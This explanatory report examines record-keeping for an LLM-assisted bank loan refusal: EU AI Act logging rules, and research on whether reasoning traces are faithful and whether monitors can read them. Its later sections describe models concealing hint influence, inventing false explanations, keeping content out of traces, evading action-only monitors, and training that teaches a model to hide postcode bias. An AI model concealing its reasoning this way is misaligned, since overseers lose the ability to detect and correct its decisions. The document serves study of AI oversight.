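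A host usually processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which numbers are added, and so how they are rounded. A customer's answer may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. Usually this makes no difference, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can decide which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that choice.

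The host may also have retired version 4.1 or changed what it adds to the prompt since the decision, and the credit agency may have corrected its report. The replay should use the stored copy of the report, because fetching it again could mean testing a different case.

Replaying a logged request many times is more informative than replaying it once. If 97 of 100 replays end in refusal, the recorded refusal is typical of the system. If only 2 do, something is probably missing from the log, though the applicant may just have been unlucky. If 55 do, the applicant has a different complaint, that the decision was close to a coin toss. None of these results proves what happened when the original decision was made at 14:02.

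### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on uses that it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include credit assessment. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The records have to support three purposes:

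- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer to monitor the system's operation

All three concern the system as a whole. Article 12 also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, which arguably means that a lending system should let the bank reconstruct each refusal. But the article doesn't list the prompt, the retrieved documents or the clerk's edits. *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, also notes the lack of specific guidance on what data to record. A bank might therefore comply with the article and still not have the records needed to settle this applicant's complaint.

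The detailed list in Article 12 applies only to remote biometric identification, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A supplier that presents this list as the legal minimum for lending software is therefore mistaken.

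Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the bank's actual retention period may depend on that law.

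Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. In the loan case, the bank is the deployer, and the software supplier is probably the provider because it sells the lending system under its own name. The host supplies one component, so unless it is also the provider of the lending system, neither article directly obliges it to keep its record of the full prompt and the version that answered. But the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The software supplier could use that agreement to obtain the host's logs.

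### The revised timetable

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the three articles on logging. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Guides from before the change, including Help Net Security's, give the old deadline of August 2026.

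According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to the late preparation of technical standards. If the lending system goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, but a private bank has no such deadline.

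A bank could thus install a system in November 2027 and never come under the logging duty, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Avoiding such a change may be hard if the system uses a hosted language model, since hosts regularly replace their models. Whether a new model counts as a significant change in the lending system's design could become an important dispute.

### The logging standards

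Two technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, connects the technical material to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that companies that follow a European standard of this kind can benefit from a presumption that they comply with the law.

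Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now gives it a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft. The European standards bodies opened the draft of the companion standard for comment on 28 May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* catalogue entry. If that schedule holds, companies would have about six months between publication and the December deadline.

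CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) states that it may change without notice. Its contents follow the purposes in Article 12, with separate parts on events that suggest a risk, possible substantial modifications and monitoring by the deployer. Companies would also have to keep reassessing which events they log.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, logs would cover routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. They would record timestamps and identifiers for components and, where privacy permits, users, but much of the list concerned errors: their codes and severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. Those records would help if the lending software crashed, but an error log would contain nothing about the refusal caused by an old credit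 report, because every component worked as designed.

The draft also let companies choose their own data format. This makes logging easier to add to existing software, but the bank, its supplier and the host could all follow the standard and still produce incompatible records.

### Six months of law, thirty days of storage

Hosts keep copies of requests for their own purposes, such as investigating abuse, and the default retention period can be much shorter than the Act's minimum. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's documentation listed a default of up to 30 days for request content kept for abuse monitoring. On those terms, the host would probably have deleted its copy by the time an applicant complained two months later. The bank should therefore save the full record when the answer arrives, or agree on a longer retention period in the contract.

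Six months may also be too short for the applicant, who might learn of the old car loan only when another bank refuses them a year later. The Act's minimum allows longer storage, but EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. Keeping logs longer needs a reason, and the time limit for legal claims over a loan refusal seems a good one.

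### The US guidance on model risk

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other federal regulators on 17 April, replaced 2011 guidance on managing the risks of the models that banks use. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, one of the other two regulators, repeats the exclusion among the main points of its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

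The guidance therefore covers a traditional statistical credit score but not a language model that recommends refusing the same applicant. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. But the guidance gives no specific advice on logging a language model's decisions.

Extending the guidance to generative AI would not by itself require banks to keep logs, because the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its section on suppliers' products would still be useful for the loan system, because it advises banks to understand and monitor a supplier's model even when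 the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

The regulators plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, which the consulting firm CRA published on 9 July 2026, still described the request as planned.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is a minor expense. If the text for one application takes up 50 kilobytes, a million applications a year need 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scanned documents might multiply this by a hundred, which a bank could still easily afford.

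The greater drawback is the risk to privacy. A full log holds incomes, debts, addresses and perhaps medical bills in one place, where a thief could copy them all at once. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A log of full prompts also reveals the bank's instructions and thresholds, which would help a dishonest applicant work out what to write on the form.

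Keeping a random sample would reduce the exposure and might be enough to monitor the system's general performance, but it would be of little use in individual disputes. If the bank keeps full records for 1% of applications, 99 out of 100 applicants who complain will have no full record. The case for full records seems strong for loans, where a refusal can do serious harm and some applicants will certainly contest it. It is much weaker for an assistant that helps staff reword emails.

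The bank can limit the risk by splitting the record in two. A small index holds the case number, times, versions and hashes, while an encrypted store, which only a few people can open, holds the application, prompt and letter. Because the hash chain covers only the index, the bank can delete an applicant's documents when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. It can also suspend deletion for any case under dispute.

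The hashes need protection too, because a monthly income in whole euros has perhaps 20,000 plausible values, and a thief could hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. The bank should therefore add a long random number to each item before hashing it, store that number with the documents and delete it along with them. Afterwards, the index still proves that the bank processed an application at 14:02, but nobody can use it to find out about the car loan.

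## Whether recorded reasoning reflects how the answer was produced

Suppose the bank's log also contains a signed reasoning trace that gives low income as the reason for the refusal. Even if the signature proves that the trace is authentic, the trace may misdescribe how the system produced the answer.

### How a trace comes about

A language model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. When it writes its recommendation, it can draw on both the application and the trace.

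The application can therefore affect the recommendation either by shaping the trace, which then shapes the recommendation, or directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the direct route a shortcut. A model that takes it can write a sensible paragraph about income and then recommend refusal on other grounds.

Training does little to prevent errors in recorded reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published training recipes for reasoning models mainly reward correct final answers, so a trace that reaches the right answer earns the reward even if some of its steps are wrong.

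### Four tiers of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access to a model's reasoning. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions.

| Tier | In the loan case | What can change on the way to this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | The numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Nothing, since this is the computation itself |
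| Raw trace | Every token written before the recommendation | Influences that never became text disappear, and reasons that played no part may appear |
| Processed trace | The provider's summary | Doubts and corrections disappear, and the reasoning may look more coherent than it was |
| User-facing explanation | The refusal letter | Clarity, company policy or persuasion may take priority over accuracy |

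For example, the raw trace might contain a statement that the income is adequate, then one that the area has many defaults, then a return to income and a refusal. A summary could reduce this to "assessed affordability and recommended refusal", and the bank would never learn that the area came up. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two tiers, so they did not measure the losses further down, though such losses are plausible.

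### What the large providers return

Ansari reported that Anthropic would return the full trace on request, but according to *Thinking*, the company's current documentation covering Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, the newer models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software can send back but cannot read. A bank that never changed the default would therefore have a log of blank traces. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may also result in a refusal.

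The restriction probably predates Ansari's survey. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but that customers had to contact their account team to get it from Claude 4 models. Ansari may have misread a setting called "enabled", which turns reasoning on but doesn't control what the customer sees.

OpenAI still offers only summaries of the reasoning, even for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers have to opt in to get them. Customers can also receive encrypted reasoning to pass back in later requests. Google's guide, which covers Gemini models up to version 3.8, describes much the same arrangement. Through these standard interfaces, the bank would get the third tier at best.

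The bank could get the raw trace by running an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full trace from the company's open-weight models and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. Some auditors, such as METR, have also seen raw reasoning that customers can't access.

### Planting a hint

Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful if the model's internal states encode the step's content and that encoding contributes to the output. Researchers can rarely check every step of a trace this way, so they rely on narrower tests.

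In a hint test, the researcher adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning trace mentions it when the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier studies of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints such as an expert's suggested answer could change a model's answer without its written reasoning ever mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it disclosed this in its traces less than 2% of the time.

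Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

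DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase probably doesn't mean that the model had become more honest. The rate also depends on the judging method. On the same 10,276 cases, a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 82.6%, while a stricter judge gave 69.7%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%, because the keyword search counted any reference to the professor, while the stricter judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's view. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

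Automatic faithfulness scores can also be misleading. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a standard faithfulness metric scored in the wrong direction when a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning trace did not mention the hint.

Using a looser keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and suggested that models systematically suppress them. That seems too strong, because an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't usually discuss its sources. But the gap does suggest that a refusal letter could leave out an influence that appears in the trace.

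A model may also pick the hinted option by chance. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for this:

Δ = (share of answers that follow the hint without disclosing it) − (share that choose the same option with no hint)

If a model follows a hint without mentioning it in 30% of cases but would choose the hinted option 8% of the time without the hint, Δ is 0.22. A high Δ is good evidence that the traces leave out a real influence, but a low Δ can't establish that they are complete, because the test covers only the cues the researcher thought to plant.

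### Changing the trace

Another test is to alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting traces short and adding mistakes, and Young reports that the effect varied greatly by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) attributes most of this variation to task difficulty, which accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain. Models reached the right answer on easy tasks despite corrupted reasoning, but on hard tasks they followed the trace even when it was wrong.

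Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning traces of three open-weight models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then added a sentence to the trace in which the model decided to avoid Einstein, either out of hatred for humans or because propagandists had misused his name. Across 50 such lists, these insertions cut the share of answers containing the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

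The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models disclosed the hateful reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the milder one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they tended to invent a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The judge applied a strict standard, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher.

A clerk who asks the model afterwards why it refused a loan should therefore put little weight on the reply. In some systems the model has no access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6, for example, did not by default carry reasoning over from one turn of a conversation to the next.

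This kind of test measures only whether the trace affects the answer. A trace can affect the answer and still omit whatever shaped the trace. The model would also probably never have written the inserted sentences, so its response to them may not be typical.

### Intervening on internal states

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for its stated reasoning in its internal states. Li and colleagues had a DeepSeek model analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take internal states as input, to detect whether the model's reasoning had included steps such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did well, but so did classifiers given only the text of the reasoning trace. The researchers recorded the internal states while the model was processing its own trace, so the probes may have detected the content of that text rather than the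 process that produced the answer.

The researchers next neutralised the direction in the model's internal states that their probe linked to identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer, though the difference is modest and the test covers one kind of step.

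In a second case, Li and colleagues tried seven ways to find a compact mechanism by which an authority's hint changed the model's answers, and none worked. The hint's influence may have been spread across the network, so this failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful. The bank couldn't try any of these methods on a closed model without the developer's help.

### School mathematics with invalid working

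A trace can also fail as an argument for its answer, which is easier to check than faithfulness if the problem has a known structure. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of school mathematics problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and of certain organs in each manatee, then asks for the total number of organs in a marsh. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the trace line by line. The program checks four things:

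- The trace defines every quantity before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained a small model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each longer length.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
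|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level, 384 had no faults in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantity. Suppose the applicant in the loan case has both a €450 card payment and the outdated €450 car loan. A trace that added the card payment twice and left out the car loan would reach the right total, but the bank would look for the error in the wrong record.

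Some of the 750 answers were probably lucky, since always answering zero would score about 15%. The model has only 124 million parameters, and the researchers warn against applying the numbers to the largest models. They also say they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace might accurately reflect a sloppy computation that happened to produce the right answer, and the model might not have used a valid trace to reach its answer.

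Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces with scrambled opening sentences. A model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, although none of its traces passed the checker. A model trained to answer without a trace solved 25%. A trace can therefore help a model compute an answer even when nobody could follow it as an argument.

### When the postcode changes the result

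Suppose the bank runs the disputed application 100 times and gets 88 refusals. It then changes only the postcode, runs the application another 100 times, and gets 15 refusals. In both sets, every trace contains a discussion of income. An income of €3,000 a month is described as "too low for this loan" in the traces with the original postcode and as "sufficient" in those with the new one.

The bank has to make sure that only the postcode changed. If the software uses the postcode to fetch local house prices, the two prompts may differ in those prices too. With the model version, instructions and retrieved documents all held constant, a difference of 73 refusals is far too large to be chance, so the postcode affects the recommendation on this file even though the traces don't mention it.

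A higher income might also have reversed the recommendation, in which case the stated reason is true but incomplete.

The postcode could have acted through the shortcut, in which case the remarks about income did not affect the recommendation. Or it could have influenced how the model judged the income as it wrote the trace, and that judgement then decided the recommendation. In the second case, altering the trace would change the recommendation, but the trace still omits the postcode's influence. An investigator could test for this by inserting a trace from one postcode's runs into a run with the other postcode. If the recommendation changes with the trace, the postcode probably acted through the written judgement. This test requires raw traces and a way to insert them, so in practice it requires an open-weight model. Comparing the two postcodes requires only ordinary access to the service.

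### Reasoning that the model has to write out

The main reply to such cases is that a model can omit only the reasoning it can do without writing. Each token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

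*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small models on problems whose steps must be done in order. Models trained to write out their reasoning solved these problems at every length, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased that reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues applied the same reasoning to hints in 2025, using Google's Gemini models. To follow a hint that is too complex to solve in one pass, a model has to work it out in its trace, where a reader might notice. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models, using questions that each model could usually answer without a hint. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance, and GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of concealed following, with a Δ of 0.38. Some of this concealment may have come from summarising, since the researchers saw only summaries of the closed models' reasoning unless they had special access.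 With hints that required modular arithmetic, concealed following fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed these hints, but almost always disclosed them.

The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to solve the puzzles silently or were less inclined to follow a hint after working it out in writing. It does show that the limit depends on the model as well as the task, so a task that forces one model to write out its working may not force a stronger model to do so. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy at decoding a hint fell when it had to answer at once. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, accuracy fell by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by at most 12 for Opus 4.8.

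Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually wrote out the steps. The researchers suspect this tendency comes from training and warn that further training could remove it.

In lending, the argument is most useful when a decision depends on a long calculation, such as reconciling several loans with a year of bank statements. A model that couldn't do this in one pass would have to write its working in the trace, though perhaps not in a form anyone could follow. Associating a postcode with a poor area is more like following a simple hint, because it probably takes the model a single step. Even after a long and correct calculation, the model has the postcode in its input when it judges whether the result is good enough, and it doesn't have to write down what decided that judgement.

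The bank could estimate which of its tasks require written reasoning by running test files with reasoning turned off and measuring how far accuracy falls. But Anthropic doesn't let customers turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI rejects the equivalent setting on GPT-6.2 Astra.

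## Whether a reader can detect problems from recorded reasoning

A reasoning trace can help a reader catch a problem even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and an accurate trace can still be useless to its reader. If the bank only wants to know which refusals deserve a second look, it can check whether a staff member or another AI model can identify them from the traces, without checking whether the traces are faithful.

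Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of readers when a reader in that class detects it in new cases more accurately than a baseline. (They call the reader a monitor, and it is often another language model.) A claim that a model is "monitorable" therefore needs to specify the reader, the property to detect and the baseline. A credit analyst might notice in a trace that the model counted a debt twice, which the clerk would miss, but the analyst might be unable to tell from the same traces whether the postcode mattered. The baseline is the accuracy anyone could achieve without the trace, for instance by always giving the most common verdict or by reading only the letter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions,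 its outputs and any other evidence.

A reasoning trace can be faithful without being monitorable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the model writes forty pages that accurately record its reasoning about a complicated business loan. The trace is faithful, but a clerk with five minutes won't find the mistake on page 31. Now suppose the model describes the income as "too low for this loan" whenever the postcode sways its decision, and as "insufficient" otherwise. The trace is misleading about the cause, but a reader who has noticed the pattern could flag every affected file.

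Some measures of recorded reasoning don't test whether it reflects what determined the model's output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score traces for legibility (whether a human can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a human would need to reach the same output). Traces that several frontier models produced on difficult benchmarks scored highly. The scores take little compute, and a developer could use them to notice that traces are becoming unintelligible. But a trace that calls an applicant's income too low and ends in a refusal could score well on both measures even if the applicant's postcode determined the decision.

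### Ten thousand refusals

Two rates describe how well a reader detects a given problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of problem files that the reader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound files that the reader flags by mistake. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), combine them by multiplication:

score = TPR × (1 − FPR)

A reader who flags everything scores 0, as does one who flags nothing. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect reader scores 1.

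Suppose the bank has 10,000 refusals, and in 1% of them the model relied on something it shouldn't have. A reader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% scores 0.855, which sounds good. The results would be:

| | Problem files | Sound files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, are real problems. In general, if b is the share of files with a problem:

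P(problem | flag) = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

For half of the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The reader is still useful, because the bank can find 90 of the 100 problems by rechecking 585 files instead of 10,000. Accuracy hides this benefit, since the reader classifies 94.95% of the files correctly, while someone who never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. When problems are rare, the bank should therefore judge the reader by the two rates and the number of files it can recheck, not by whether the reader is more accurate than the baseline.

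### A jury with the answer key

Li and colleagues tested monitoring on the security study described earlier, in which a DeepSeek model analysed code for flaws. The reader was a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1). Each juror received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged whether a flaw existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The researchers took a majority vote on each point and used the results to label the case correct, partially correct or incorrect.

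They compared these labels with a human's on 59 analyses that they had not used to prepare the jury. The jury matched the human's label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline on analyses by two larger models. Across all three models, the human judged 34 analyses incorrect. The jury labelled only 4 of these incorrect and most of the rest partially correct.

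In one case, the DeepSeek model produced an expert-sounding but wrong analysis, according to which null characters in the middle of a text would make a program reserve too little memory, so that copying the text would overflow it. In fact, the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the measured and copied lengths match and nothing overflows. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously, but two humans rejected it.

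The task was difficult, but human experts agreed on it moderately well. A second expert who saw exactly what the jury saw had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 with the first, while the jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. An attempt to fix this with a stricter rubric, which required quoted code as evidence, made the jury label almost nothing as correct.

Such a jury would probably do better in practice than in this test, because the researchers deliberately overrepresented cases that monitors get wrong. The jury also did better at the simpler task of separating correct analyses from all others. Its accuracy was 66% against a baseline of 53%, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. A mixed jury with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached 71%. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better monitors.

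On that simpler task, the jury flagged 25 of the 28 faulty analyses and 17 of the 31 sound ones. If its error rates were the same on the bank's 10,000 refusals, it would flag about 5,500 of them, and fewer than 2% of those would have real problems, which is little better than picking files at random.

The researchers found some evidence that the model's stated reasoning contributed to its verdicts, so the jury's failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful. A bank that concluded otherwise might spend money on longer, more explicit traces when it needed a better reader.

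### A monitor that didn't need the trace

In Li and colleagues' second study, the monitor succeeded. The DeepSeek model answered 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. With the note, it chose the professor's option 112 times. It answered 48 of those questions correctly without the note, so the note plausibly caused those mistakes.

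GPT-5.4 then received the question, the trace, the answer and the correct answer for 22 cases, half of which the professor had swayed. It correctly classified all 22 as swayed or not. But every swayed case ended in the professor's option and every other case in the correct one, so checking only whether the final answer was correct would also have classified all 22 correctly. Nearly three-quarters of the traces mentioned the professor, but the experiment gives no evidence that these mentions helped GPT-5.4 classify the cases.

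Any test of trace reading should therefore include a reader who sees everything except the trace. If that reader could identify refusals driven by postcode from the application and the letter alone, the bank would not need to store the traces for this purpose. The bank's case is also harder because nobody can give the monitor the correct decision on a loan.

### Licensing statements

Li and colleagues want every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning to come with a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and its scope, the kind of reasoning examined (such as a raw trace or a summary), and each link between the model and the reader's verdict. For each link, it records whether a test supported it, a test failed to support it, or the researchers assumed it. A conclusion is licensed, meaning that the evidence justifies it, if tests support every link it needs.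 It is conditionally licensed if it relies on an assumed link but on none that a test failed to support. Otherwise, it is not licensed.

Their example is a university that uses the DeepSeek model as a tutor and worries about its deference to authority:

| Link | Status | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Tested, unsupported | Not licensed: showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer |
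| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported | Licensed: using the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar cases |

The format would expose a common trick, in which a company shows that its model writes out its reasoning and then advertises the model as explainable. But the rules can give companies a reason to avoid testing. An inconclusive test counts as "unsupported" and blocks the conclusion, whereas an untested link only makes the conclusion conditional. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a description of how someone could test each assumed link. A regulator that adopted the format could also set a deadline for the test.

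### Traces in frontier models

Guan and colleagues built the broadest set of monitorability tests so far, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the prompt and measure whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning trace that the change influenced the answer. A bank might want to check in this way whether a postcode influenced a decision. Others measure whether a monitor can identify the method the model used, or tell whether the output has a certain property, such as code written to cheat on its tests.

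In late 2025, Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read reasoning traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scales they examined. They also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. A bank with a choice of models could accept the extra computation in exchange for easier monitoring. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to reason more briefly sometimes leaves monitorability intact, though its models were too weak to test on long agentic tasks.

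More recently, OpenAI's system card for its Astra model reports lower monitorability than for earlier models on the company's standard evaluations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for causes at each stage of a model's development. The researchers measured how well a model solves problems without writing anything down and how well it can control the content of its trace when asked. They used these measures as proxies and did not measure monitors directly.

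The first proxy rises as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers spend most of initial training trying to lower this number, so the researchers' finding implies that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link in a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two measures move together in their own models.

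Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise the second proxy. This is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their traces and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, in which case a reader loses nothing. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as intelligence increases.

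AISI reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests of models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to predict which oversight methods would weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

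According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their traces when told to, and at getting past monitors that see only their actions.

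The jump from 6 to 40 minutes weakens the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning on long tasks. A person might take about half an hour to reconcile several loans with a year of bank statements, so the bank can no longer assume that Astra couldn't do this without writing down its reasoning. The jump doesn't show that Astra could, because the minutes are only estimates of difficulty and competition problems differ from bank reconciliation.

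A reader may miss a problem even when the model needs its reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows this in four open-weight models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, at three levels of necessity. A bank could run such tests on an open-weight model, but it can't repeat OpenAI's or AISI's tests on a closed model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators that independent evaluators can track over time.

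### Rewarding and penalising traces

If a trace mentions the postcode, the developer might be tempted to train the model to stop. Suppose a developer trains the lending model on past loans. The model earns 1 point for each correct prediction of whether the borrower repaid and loses 0.5 points whenever its trace mentions the postcode. Predictions that use the postcode are right 83% of the time, and those that ignore it are right 80% of the time. The average rewards are:

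- using the postcode and mentioning it: 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33
- ignoring the postcode: 0.80
- using the postcode without mentioning it: 0.83

The training favours the last option, which removes the mention of postcodes but keeps the bias. The developer intended to penalise the use of postcodes but could only penalise what the monitor detected. Anyone who later reads the traces will find no sign of the bias.

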